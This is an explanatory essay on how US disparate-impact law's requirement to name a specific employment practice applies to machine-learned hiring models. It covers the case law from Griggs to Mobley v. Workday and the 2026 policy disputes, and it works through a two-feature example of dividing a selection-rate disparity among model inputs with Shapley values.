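# Attributing a Disparity to a Specific Part of a Learned Model

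## The legal demand to name a practice, and what a learned model is made of

Employers, lenders and landlords screen applicants with statistical models, which can favour members of one group far more often than members of another even when they contain no rule about group membership. Attribution is the attempt to trace that difference to particular parts of a model or to choices made in building it. American anti-discrimination law often requires a person who challenges a difference in outcomes to name the practice that caused it. Courts developed this requirement in cases about diploma rules, written tests and supervisors' judgment. A model fitted to data is different from these, and it is far from obvious which part of it, if any, is the "practice".

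The leading statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers intentional discrimination and disparate impact, which is liability for a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

### Measuring a disparity

A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who receive the favourable outcome, such as an interview or a job. A disparity is a difference between two groups' selection rates. An analyst can state it as a gap in percentage points or as a ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher, and the two measures can give different impressions. Rates of 10% and 5% have a gap of only 5 points but a ratio of 0.5. Rates of 98% and 90% have a larger gap, 8 points, but a ratio of about 0.92, which looks small as a disparity even though the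 second group's applicants are rejected five times as often (10% against 2%).

The best-known test is the four-fifths rule. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, the federal agency that administers Title VII) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", the Guidelines' term for a disparity that calls for justification. If the highest rate is 60%, the threshold is 48%.

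This is only a rule of thumb. The Guidelines allow a smaller difference to count when it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one to be set aside when the numbers are small. Suppose an employer selects 6 of 10 applicants from one group and 3 of 10 from another. The ratio is 0.5, well below the threshold, but if the employer had picked nine of the twenty applicants at random, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 37% of the time. With a thousand applicants in each group, the same rates would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Courts therefore look at significance tests as well as ratios, but neither identifies the cause of a disparity.

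### The three steps of a case

A Title VII disparate impact case has three steps under 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k). The claimant must first show that the employer uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, one that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity.

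Every step after the first depends on which practice the claimant named. An employer defending a typing test will bring evidence about typing. If the chosen practice involves a score computed from four hundred inputs, the employer needs evidence about either the whole score or one of its inputs, and these may be very different things to prove.

### From Griggs to the 1991 Act

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact under Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where the practices at issue were easy to identify. A North Carolina power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. The company had written these requirements down and applied each one to everybody. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The Court found that neither the diploma nor the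 tests had a significant relation to doing the work.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Court went further and allowed claimants to challenge one stage of a process even when the process as a whole showed no disparity against their group. Black candidates for promotion in a state agency passed a written test at about 68% of the white rate, but the state then promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Court held that the final promotion rates did not excuse the test.

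*Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) concerned a practice that was harder to identify. Clara Watson, a Black bank employee, had lost four promotions to white colleagues, and the bank had no formal criteria, only its supervisors' judgment. The Court agreed that disparate impact analysis could apply to such subjective decisions. But four justices, a plurality without the force of a majority, worried that employers would adopt quotas to protect themselves if any imbalance in a workforce could expose their unwritten judgments to legal challenge. They therefore made the claimant responsible for "isolating and identifying the specific employment practices" that caused the imbalance.

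A majority adopted that language a year later in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Nonwhite workers at Alaskan salmon canneries held most of the unskilled cannery jobs, while white workers held most of the better-paid jobs elsewhere in the business. The workers challenged several practices together, including nepotism, separate hiring channels and the lack of objective criteria. The Court held that the overall imbalance was not enough and sent the case back for proof that specific elements of the hiring process had caused the disparity. Under this specific-practice requirement, the claimant must identify the particular practice that causes the disparity. Justice Stevens argued in dissent that proof of numerous questionable practices should strengthen a claim of causation rather than weaken it.

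Congress responded to *Wards Cove* in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. It returned the burden of proving business necessity to the employer, after the Court had moved it to the claimant. It compromised on causation. Section 2000e-2(k)(1)(B)(i) requires the claimant to show that "each particular challenged employment practice causes a disparate impact", unless the claimant can demonstrate to the court that "the elements of a respondent's decisionmaking process are not capable of separation for analysis". Then "the decisionmaking process may be analyzed as one employment practice".

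This is the inseparability exception. The claimant, who usually has less access to the process than the employer, must show inseparability. The word "may" leaves the court some discretion. Most important for trained models, the test is whether the elements can be separated *for analysis*, not whether the employer ran them as separate stages. A method that computes each model input's share of the disparity might therefore seem to defeat the exception every time, unless a court first asks whether those shares mean anything. Courts have begun to apply this text to algorithms, though Congress wrote it with human decisions in mind.

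The Supreme Court returned to causation in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a case about how a state agency distributed tax credits for low-income housing around Dallas. The Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but insisted on a "robust causality requirement". It held that a claim that relies on a statistical disparity fails unless the claimant can point to "a defendant's policy or policies causing that disparity". It also expected the claimant to allege facts at the pleading stage, or to produce statistical evidence, demonstrating the causal connection. The Fair Housing Act has no counterpart to the inseparability exception, so the Court did not have to reconcile such an exception with the causality requirement.

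### The contest of 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, of April 2025, turned federal policy against disparate impact liability. In February 2026 the chair of the EEOC asked the Justice Department whether disparate impact liability under Title VII was constitutional as the EEOC applied it. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered in an opinion dated 9 June that it was not. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that liability for effects alone pushes employers to manage their workforces by race to avoid being sued. The Office would keep disparate impact only as a tool for detecting practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

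The opinion then sets three limits. Employers need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Claimants must prove that an equally effective alternative exists. Claimants must also meet a strict duty on causation, from the complaint onwards. They have to name the practice, "plausibly allege factual content showing that the practice causes the disparate impact", and later prove that it does, ruling out both external factors and the employer's other practices. In its press release of the same day, the Justice Department described the duty as showing that the specific practice "directly caused" the unequal outcomes, but the opinion does not use "directly" to describe the duty. The difference could matter for a model, where a group's circumstances often affect the outcome through several intermediate variables.

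The opinion departs less from existing law on causation than on its other points. The 1991 Act already demands proof for each challenged practice, and *Inclusive Communities* already mentions the pleading stage. The Office of Legal Counsel states that Congress in 1991 left the specific-causation requirement of *Wards Cove* in place, but it never cites section 2000e-2(k)(1)(B), which contains both the requirement and the inseparability exception to it. Nor does the Office argue that the exception is invalid or narrow, or explain how it would operate under the stricter duty. In a footnote, the Office reasons that without a specific practice, an employer would not know what it had to justify. That is a fair point about a bare imbalance in a workforce, but it does not work against the exception, under which the employer knows it has to justify the whole decision process.

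The Office's theory also affects which practice would be worth naming. If a case is meant to expose probable intent, the natural target is something a person chose, such as a data source or a cut-off score, rather than a single weight in a network, whose value nobody at an employer chooses.

In a reply whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the Office mischaracterises the standard of proof, offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate, and ignores decades of Supreme Court decisions applying it. Morenoff (2026), writing from the other side of the debate, calls the constitutional analysis admirable but finds that the Office has not reconciled it with the text of section 2(a)(2), which the *Griggs* Court cited in a footnote when it recognised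 disparate impact liability.

The opinion's practical reach is narrower than its language. Kim and Johnson point out that such opinions do not bind anyone outside the executive branch and deserve no special weight there. The 1991 text, including its exception, still stands, as do the Supreme Court's decisions on it. Workers can still bring private suits after filing a charge with the EEOC. A court could adopt the Office's reasoning, but that reasoning relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision about voting rights, which the court would have to extend to employment. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes that existing civil rights law remains one of the few means of holding automated hiring to account. She adds that these systems can reject qualified people for reasons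 that not even the employer can adequately explain. If she is right, a duty to plead the exact cause before seeing any of the employer's records would be hard to meet.

The Uniform Guidelines are in a weaker position than the statute. The Office of Legal Counsel objects to them partly on causation. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose total selection process has an adverse impact should then examine the individual components, which the Office considers the claimant's job. The EEOC listed their rescission among ten planned regulatory actions in July, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). In the latest reported step, the agency sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's version of the four-fifths rule remains in place until a final rule takes effect.

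Other agencies have moved faster. The government's personnel office, OPM, cited the June opinion when it removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. That change took effect on 31 July and has limited practical consequences for private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Labor Department's office for federal contractors rescinded its own copy of the Guidelines, 41 CFR Part 60-3, effective 26 October, as part of the changes described in Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework*. *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025), a statement from SIOP, the industrial psychologists' professional society, had argued that dropping the Guidelines without a replacement would undermine hiring on merit.

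Even without the Guidelines, claimants would have to name a practice, because that duty comes from Title VII itself. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges that its power to make legislative rules under Title VII covers only procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. Employers would lose a familiar numerical threshold and instructions for checking components.

### The parts of a learned model

A learned model is a mathematical function whose general form is chosen by its makers and whose details are fitted to data by a computer. Its inputs are features, which are facts about an applicant in numerical form, such as years of experience, or a 1 for a referral and a 0 for none. Its parameters are the numbers that determine how the inputs combine. In the simplest kind of model, each feature has one parameter, called a weight, and the model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get a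 score. A threshold turns the score into a decision, with only applicants above it going forward. The employer or vendor often sets the threshold by hand after fitting, so two employers can use the same model and get different disparities from it.

A neural network repeats this weighted sum many times, in internal units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up weighted numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple operation such as replacing any negative total with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. Large networks have billions of parameters. Anyone can look up what a feature like "referral" means in the application form, but internal units have no labels, so researchers have to find out what they do by experiment.

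The fitting is called training. It needs data, typically past applicants with some recorded result such as a hiring decision or a later performance rating, and an objective, which is a single quantity to minimize, usually the average error between the model's predictions and the recorded results. The procedure starts from arbitrary parameter values and measures the error on a batch of examples. It then calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce that error, makes all the changes at once, and repeats the process with the next batch. After many thousands of rounds the parameters hardly change and the model is ready for use, without anyone having decided how much a gap in employment should count.

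Older screening software often had stages that a person had designed. For example, one program extracted dates from a résumé, another computed years of experience, and a written formula combined that figure with a test score. A claimant could challenge each stage separately, much as in *Teal*. In end-to-end training, the makers instead fit all the parameters together to one objective, from résumé text to score, without designing any stage by hand for a stated purpose. Any specialization among the network's parts is a by-product of reducing the error.

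Claims about what caused an outcome also depend on the difference between an association and the result of an intervention. Two things are associated when they tend to occur together. An intervention changes one thing while holding the others fixed, to see what happens to the outcome. Suppose a model's only input is years of experience, and applicants from one district tend to have less of it. A table of outcomes would show that living in that district is associated with rejection. But editing the district on an application would not change the score, because the model does not use it, while editing the years of experience would.

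Section 2000e-2(k) uses the word "causes", which suggests that an association is not enough. Causation is easier to test in a model than in the decisions of Clara Watson's supervisors. An analyst with access to a model can give it the same candidate again with a single fact changed, and can do this a million times in an afternoon. Nobody could do that with the supervisors. The result still depends on what the analyst chooses to change, what value replaces the old one, and what stays fixed, and the model's code does not determine those choices.

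### Two features and one gap

Suppose an employer's model has two features: A, the applicant has no gap in employment, and B, the applicant came with a referral. Each is 1 if true and 0 if false. Training has given both a weight of 1 and the threshold is 1.5, so the model selects only applicants who have both A and B. Within each group, A and B are independent, so people with no employment gap are just as likely as others in their group to have a referral. The share of a group with both is therefore the share with A multiplied by the share with B.

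| | Has A (no employment gap) | Has B (a referral) | Has both, and so selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Group 2 | 50% | 60% | 30% |

Out of 1,000 applicants from each group, the model selects 600 from Group 1 and 300 from Group 2. The gap is 30 percentage points and the ratio of selection rates is 0.5, far below the four-fifths threshold. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap this large among this many applicants.

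Lawyers knew this structure well before machine learning reached hiring. Paetzold and Willborn's *Deconstructing Disparate Impact* calls it concurrence, when an employer screens applicants with two or more practices, and shows that it complicates the proof of causation even when each practice is a separate written rule. In the model, the two conditions are instead the joint effect of two weights and a threshold, and the employer may never have stated either condition.

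The model's inputs, weights, and threshold are all known, as is the share of each group with each feature. A claimant could blame the treatment of employment gaps, since Group 2 is furthest behind there, or the reliance on referrals. They could also blame the requirement to satisfy both at once, the threshold that creates that requirement, or the past hiring records from which the weights were learned. Which of these is the particular employment practice that caused the 30-point disparity?

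## The view that the whole model is the practice

The claimant in that example could name the whole model as the practice instead of choosing among those possibilities. On this view, the selection rates of 60% and 30% are enough to show causation, and the employer must then justify the score. Nobody has to divide the 30-point gap among the model's parts.

*Griggs* gives the view some support. One of Duke Power's two tests was the Wonderlic, a short intelligence test with fifty questions. Black and white applicants' results probably differed more on some questions than on others, but the Court never asked which ones. It treated the requirement to pass as the practice. A model that turns an application into a score serves much the same purpose as the test. Section 2000e-2(k) requires a "particular" practice, but that practice need not be the smallest part that can be identified.

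### Consistency, replicability and flatness

The most direct defence of the view is *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026), by the law professors Yunsieg Kim (not the Pauline Kim who replied to the Office of Legal Counsel) and Jacob Eisler. They think disparate impact law suits algorithms better than it suits people.

Kim and Eisler first argue that a model is more consistent than a hiring manager. A model applies the same criteria, with the same weights, to everybody. A manager may rate two identical résumés differently because of fatigue, mood or the order in which they arrive, so a pattern of rejections may be only a series of unrelated decisions. Kim and Eisler concede that language models add some randomness to each answer, but argue that the overall pattern stays stable. They cite a 2025 experiment by Jiafu An and colleagues, in which language models evaluated about 361,000 résumés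 over 500 iterations and showed consistent racial and gender disparities.

Replicability is the advantage that a model has over Clara Watson's supervisors: an analyst can run it again and confirm the result.

Their third property is flatness. A manager's decision mixes written criteria with bias, office culture and personal feeling, any of which could exclude people on its own. They write that an algorithm is "one model, one set of inputs, one set of weights, and one output".

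Flatness is the weakest of the three if Kim and Eisler mean it to show that a model has no parts worth examining. They point out that a neural network repeats one kind of operation many times, but a spreadsheet does too, and its owner can still find a single bad formula. They do establish that a model has no competing motives to disentangle. That may be enough for their legal argument, because they read the first step of a disparate impact case as requiring proof that a practice produces a disparity, not proof of how it does so internally. Opacity then becomes a problem for the employer, who will have trouble showing that a model's scores are job related without being able to explain how the model reaches them.

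A model is also consistent only within one version and one group of settings. If the vendor retrains the model or a customer moves the threshold, the disparity can change, so a claimant in court has to say which version made the decisions and when.

Kim and Eisler draw their main contrast with *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011). About 1.5 million women wanted to sue Wal-Mart together over pay and promotion, which the company left largely to its local managers. The Supreme Court refused to let the case proceed as a class action, because the women had not shown that thousands of managers used their discretion in a common way. A single algorithm applied to every applicant would supply the common practice that the women could not show. The Court drew a similar contrast, observing that a biased test given to all applicants would clearly raise a common question.

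*Dukes* does not prove quite as much as Kim and Eisler need. The ruling concerned whether the women had enough in common to sue as a class, and the Court had already accepted in *Watson* that discretion could be a practice. Kim and Eisler acknowledge this in a footnote. The case shows that dispersed decisions are hard to treat as a single practice, but it leaves open whether a centralised decision is always a single practice.

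### What courts have accepted so far

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading case. Workday sells personnel software, including tools that compare applicants with job postings. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. The federal court in San Francisco dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), the court found it unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" Mobley was challenging.

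Mobley's amended complaint did better. In the *Mobley v. Workday order* (July 2024), Judge Rita Lin accepted "Workday's use of algorithmic decision-making tools to screen applicants" as the specific practice. Workday objected that the tools varied from employer to employer. Lin answered that Mobley had plausibly alleged a "common component" that discriminated, since he had been rejected across many industries. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that software made the decision but is not evidence that the software treats groups differently. To infer different treatment, Lin relied on the number of rejections and on Mobley's allegations about biased training data and personality tests. At that stage, a complaint only needs to make the inference plausible.

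In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), she found that he had adequately alleged a "unified policy", namely the use of Workday's AI recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Kim and Eisler treat that phrase as confirmation that an algorithm is a particular practice. But Lin's ruling was narrower, because she applied a standard close to plausibility and left Workday free to show later that its system "does not operate in a unified way".

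Lin's treatment of employers' settings is more useful to the whole-model view. Workday argued that each customer chooses whether to turn the AI features on. Lin replied that the group included only people whom the AI had assessed. Applicants would not belong in the group if an employer picked the criteria and Workday's software merely carried them out, because Workday would then be like the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer used to sort applicants by age. She also held that a policy could be unified even if its effects differed between employers, much as a national promotion policy may have a larger effect in some regions.

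The 2026 rulings have added little on this point. In March, as HR Dive reported, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that issue immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Her June decision was mostly procedural. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly runs its screening tools from its headquarters there. She also let a disability claim based on proxies proceed. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment history as an example of a proxy, which is feature A in the two-feature model. A claimant can evidently name the whole tool as the practice and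 still offer a theory about one of its inputs.

Workday now disputes Lin's provisional view that its features form a single practice. On 10 November 2026 it opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes and asked her to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filings. The plaintiffs challenge three features: Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits an opening; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built them, trained them on different data, and left customers to switch them on and configure them. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

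If Workday is right about those facts, Kim and Eisler's argument would help it in one respect, because three separately trained models are not "one model" with "one set of weights". The argument would support treating Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight as separate practices more readily than treating the bundle as a single policy.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and offered no opinion on causation. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is one party's account, and the comparison is limited evidence because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. A useful test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants with the feature on and with it off.

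In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, two Black rental applicants with housing vouchers, Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, sued the company whose tenant-screening score had counted against them. They named the SafeRent Score as the practice. They also objected that it relied on credit history and ignored the voucher, which would pay much of the rent. In July 2023 a federal judge in Massachusetts allowed their race discrimination claim under the Fair Housing Act to go forward. SafeRent later settled for about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and the court approved the settlement in November 2024. No court decided whether the score caused a racial disparity or, if so, whether ignoring vouchers was the reason.

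In *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Cas. Co* (2023), heard in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, two Black homeowners blamed State Farm's fraud-detection software for the way the company handled their claims. They relied on a survey of about 800 Midwestern policyholders. According to the survey, State Farm had processed 39% of white policyholders' claims within a month but only 30% of Black policyholders' claims, and it had asked 46% of white policyholders for extra material, compared with 64% of Black policyholders. Judge Virginia Kendall accepted the decision to automate claims processing with algorithmic tools as a specific policy, according to Clausen Miller's *Claims-handling Discrimination May Trigger FHA Liability*.

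The survey measured delay and paperwork, not any model's scores. The homeowners listed several products from outside vendors and alleged that State Farm used "these or similar tools", so they could not yet say which model had sent their claims for extra scrutiny. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* records that the court limited the first phase of evidence-gathering to the algorithmic tools and that evidence-gathering was still under way in February 2026.

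In all three cases, judges accepted a broad description of the practice before seeing how the software worked. This helps claimants who have only a rejection letter. It is weaker support for the claim that a trained model is a single practice, which no judge in these cases has yet had to decide on a full record.

### When a process counts as one

A claimant who persuades the court that the model is a particular practice does not need the inseparability exception. The exception matters if the court sees the model as a collection of elements, or as one element in a longer process. Courts have developed the exception mostly in disputes about hiring and promotion decisions made by people.

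Some courts have allowed plaintiffs to challenge a promotion process as a whole. In *Chin v. Port Authority* (2012), Asian American police officers in New York and New Jersey challenged a process for promotion to sergeant that involved commanding officers, senior chiefs and the superintendent. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a verdict based on the whole process. The Fifth Circuit took a similar approach in *McClain v. Lufkin Industries* (2008), where a Texas manufacturer had let its managers decide promotions largely by subjective judgment.

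The Fifth Circuit had been stricter in *Munoz v. Orr* (2000), which comes closer to machine screening. Hispanic civilian employees challenged a partly automated Air Force system that ranked candidates on set factors before a supervisor chose among them. They complained about particular factors but challenged the system as a whole, and the court held that the elements they had listed could be separated. In *Davis v. Cintas* (2013), the Sixth Circuit likewise rejected a challenge to a company's entire hiring system because the claimant had not shown that its series of defined steps could not be separated.

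Courts have therefore tended to divide processes with defined and recorded steps, and to treat those that depend on loose judgment as a whole. This counts against the whole-model view, since a model's workings are recorded more fully than any manager's. An employer could cite *Munoz* and list four hundred inputs. The claimant's best reply is that personnel officials chose and defined the Air Force's factors and could give a reason for each, whereas nobody chose or defined a network's weights in that way. Applicants also don't pass or fail at a weight, as they did at the steps in *Davis*.

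A better argument for this view comes from a congressional memorandum of October 1991, which the Civil Rights Act of that year made the only legislative history that courts may use on the question. Under the memorandum, "functionally-integrated practices" may count as one practice when they are components of the same criterion or test. Its example is *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. Together the two rules excluded about 41% of women and under 1% of men.

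Height and weight requirements are easy to separate, since measuring and weighing applicants would show how many women each rule excluded. The memorandum still allows a court to combine them, because the state used both to measure strength. By that reasoning, the features in a hiring model can be one practice if they all serve one score for one purpose, even if an analyst can compute a share for each. The argument is stronger for a model that predicts a defined result, such as first-year sales, than for one that estimates a vague "fit". In either case, the memorandum permits a court to combine the parts but does not require it to.

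Congress wrote the exception and the memorandum for Title VII, so they don't apply to every case. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that the older rule of *Wards Cove* still governs age discrimination claims, and the Fair Housing Act has no inseparability exception either. The age claim in *Mobley* and the claims against State Farm therefore depend on the software itself being a specific practice.

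### Why the group does worse

British law separates the question of which practice disadvantages a group from the question of why it does so, while American arguments often treat them as one. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a test called the Core Skills Assessment to become eligible for promotion. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40% of the white rate, and the gap between candidates aged 35 or over and younger ones was about as large, but nobody could explain either gap.

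The Court of Appeal had required the claimants to show why the test disadvantaged their groups, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Lady Hale held that the Equality Act 2010 requires claimants to show a causal link between the employer's "provision, criterion or practice" and the disadvantage, but not to explain that link. The reason might lie in the test, in society, or in something nobody had identified. An employer could still justify the test, or show that a particular candidate had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not turning up.

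*Essop* treats a test much as the whole-model view treats a model. It doesn't bind American courts, but they reached a similar result in *Griggs*, where the unequal effect of the diploma rule came from unequal schooling that Duke Power had not provided. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion would require claimants to rule out external factors, a stricter duty that would be much harder to reconcile with that approach.

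### Stages, pipelines and inputs

*Connecticut v. Teal* both supports the view and creates a difficulty for it. Suppose the two-feature model selects 600 of 1,000 people from Group 1 and 300 of 1,000 from Group 2, and recruiters then choose 200 from each group for interview. The final rates are equal, at 20%, but the model has kept 700 members of Group 2 from reaching a recruiter, compared with 400 members of Group 1. Under *Teal*, those 700 can challenge the model, because Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete. Justice Powell, dissenting from the 5–4 decision, argued that disparate impact is about groups, so a balanced result for the group should defeat the claim.

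One objection to this view is that a court that can examine the parts of a hiring process can also examine the parts of a model. An employer might say that *Teal* then requires the claimant to keep dividing until nothing is left to divide. The usual reply is that the written test in *Teal* was a barrier, because candidates who failed it were rejected whatever their other merits. In most models no single input works that way, because a good value on one can make up for a poor value on another. The two-feature model is an exception. Its threshold excludes anyone who lacks either feature, so each feature works much like the test in *Teal*, and a claimant could reasonably name either one. Whether a model is one practice may therefore depend on how it combines its inputs, which varies from model to model.

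Real hiring systems also involve more than one model. One program may extract facts from a résumé, another may compare them with the job, and a third may rank the results before a recruiter reads the first fifty. Kim and Eisler recognise that applicants cannot see which program did what. They think testing with fictitious applicants, compulsory reporting of outcomes and regulators' audits could supply the missing information.

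That answer works for software if somebody has kept the intermediate results. The claimant can compare the groups before and after each program and name the one where the disparity appears. If nobody kept the results, the claimant has a fair case for the inseparability exception. Human reviewers are harder to account for. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin held that applicants could share a claim however much weight employers gave to Workday's recommendations, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. But a recruiter who never opens the scores breaks the causal chain between the model and the hiring decision, so proof that the model is biased does not establish that it changed who got hired.

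Defendants sometimes want the division to go further. In August 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed a defence for landlords, lenders and insurers accused of using a discriminatory model. The defendant could list the model's main inputs and show that none was a substitute or close proxy for a protected characteristic, and that the model predicted credit risk or served a similar valid objective. Other versions of the defence covered standard industry models and models that a neutral expert had validated.

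Checking inputs one at a time can miss the whole disparity. A model might use two traits, X and Y, each held by half the people in each group. Everyone in Group 1 has both traits or neither, while everyone in Group 2 has exactly one. Neither trait alone helps predict a person's group, so neither is a proxy. Yet a network that learned to select people whose X and Y match would choose everyone in Group 1 and nobody in Group 2. Real data are rarely so neat, but networks do combine inputs this way. In *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, Scherer, King and Mrkonich even call the final parameters, rather than the original attributes, the true predictors in deep learning.

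HUD abandoned the input-by-input defence after heavy criticism. Its final rule of September 2020 contained a different defence for predictive models, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked that rule before it took effect. In 2023 HUD returned to its earlier standard, which has no special defence for algorithms.

Claimants have their own reason to challenge part of the model rather than the whole. An employer can usually defend a whole score with a study showing that people who score well do well in the job. Suppose that, in the two-feature model, referrals predict performance and employment gaps do not. The combined rule might still pass such a study because of the referrals. But a model that used referrals alone would select 75% of Group 1 and 60% of Group 2, halving the gap to 15 points. A claimant who suspected this would do better to identify the treatment of employment gaps as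 the practice and make the employer justify it.

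## The view that an input feature can be named

On this view, the practice being challenged is the employer's use of one feature, such as employment gaps. To make the employer justify that use, and not only the score as a whole, a claimant needs evidence of how much it contributes to the disparity. *Griggs* is a precedent, since a diploma requirement is in effect a feature weighted so heavily that nothing else can make up for lacking a diploma.

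*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports that a lender's disparate impact review usually begins with what each feature contributes to the disparity. The lender may then drop a troublesome feature or transform it, for example by replacing income with the ratio of debt to income. This routine suited logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes that gives each feature one weight and typically uses few features. It is less clear that it suits a model with hundreds of features.

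### Explaining a rejection and explaining a disparity

Most explanation software starts from a single prediction and asks which features lowered this applicant's score. A disparity needs a different calculation, because a feature can account for a great many rejections without treating the groups differently. The two-feature model shows how. It rejects applicants who lack A (no employment gap), B (a referral) or both:

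| | Lacks only B | Lacks only A | Lacks both | All rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 30% | 20% | 70% |

One applicant in five is rejected only because they lack a referral, and any of them would be right to complain about it. But this share is the same in both groups, so it adds nothing to the 30-point gap. Half of the gap comes from applicants who lack only A. The other half comes from applicants who lack both A and a referral, and there is no obvious way to say which missing feature caused their rejection.

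### Dividing the 30 points

The usual way to divide a joint effect is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out what a group of players had won together. Here the players are the features, and the amount to share is the disparity. The calculation needs a value function, v(S), which gives the number of percentage points by which the disparity falls when the analyst neutralises every feature in the set S. If there are n features, the share of feature k is

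φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes k, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before k. The second is the further fall in the disparity from neutralising k after those in S. A feature's share is therefore its average effect over all the orders in which the analyst could neutralise the features. With two features there are two orders, and each counts for half.

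The formula does not define what it means to neutralise a feature. One option is to give Group 2 the same rate as Group 1. If 80% of Group 2 had no employment gap, instead of 50%, the model would select 80% × 60% = 48% of them, and the disparity would fall by 18 points, from 30 to 12. If the analyst had equalised referrals first, the disparity would already have fallen to 22.5 points, and equalising A would remove all of it. Equalising A second cuts the disparity more because more of the people who gain an unbroken work history then also have a referral. The average of 18 and 22.5 is 20.25 points. For B, the cuts are 7.5 points when it is equalised first and 12 when it is equalised second, which average 9.75.

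The analyst could instead ask what would happen if the model dropped a requirement. Without A, it would select everyone with a referral, which is 75% of Group 1 and 60% of Group 2, and the gap would be 15 points. Without B, it would select 80% and 50%, and the gap would stay at 30 points. If it dropped both, it would select everyone.

| Cut in the disparity, in points | A first | A second | Share of A | B first | B second | Share of B |
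|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 2 gets Group 1's rates | 18 | 22.5 | 20.25 | 7.5 | 12 | 9.75 |
| The model drops the requirement | 15 | 30 | 22.5 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

Both rows add up to 30 and both are correct, but they measure different things. An employer could truthfully say that abandoning referrals would not narrow the gap at all, while the claimant's expert could truthfully testify that referrals account for almost a third of it. In the second row, the Shapley value splits the 15 points from people who lack both features evenly, giving 7.5 to each feature.

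The attribution also depends on the measure of disparity. Dropping B raises both groups' selection rates by 20 points, which doesn't change the gap but improves the ratio from 0.5 to 0.625. Dropping A improves the ratio to 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. If the analyst repeats the dropping calculation with the ratio, A gets 67.5% of the improvement and B gets 32.5%, the same proportions as in the first row.

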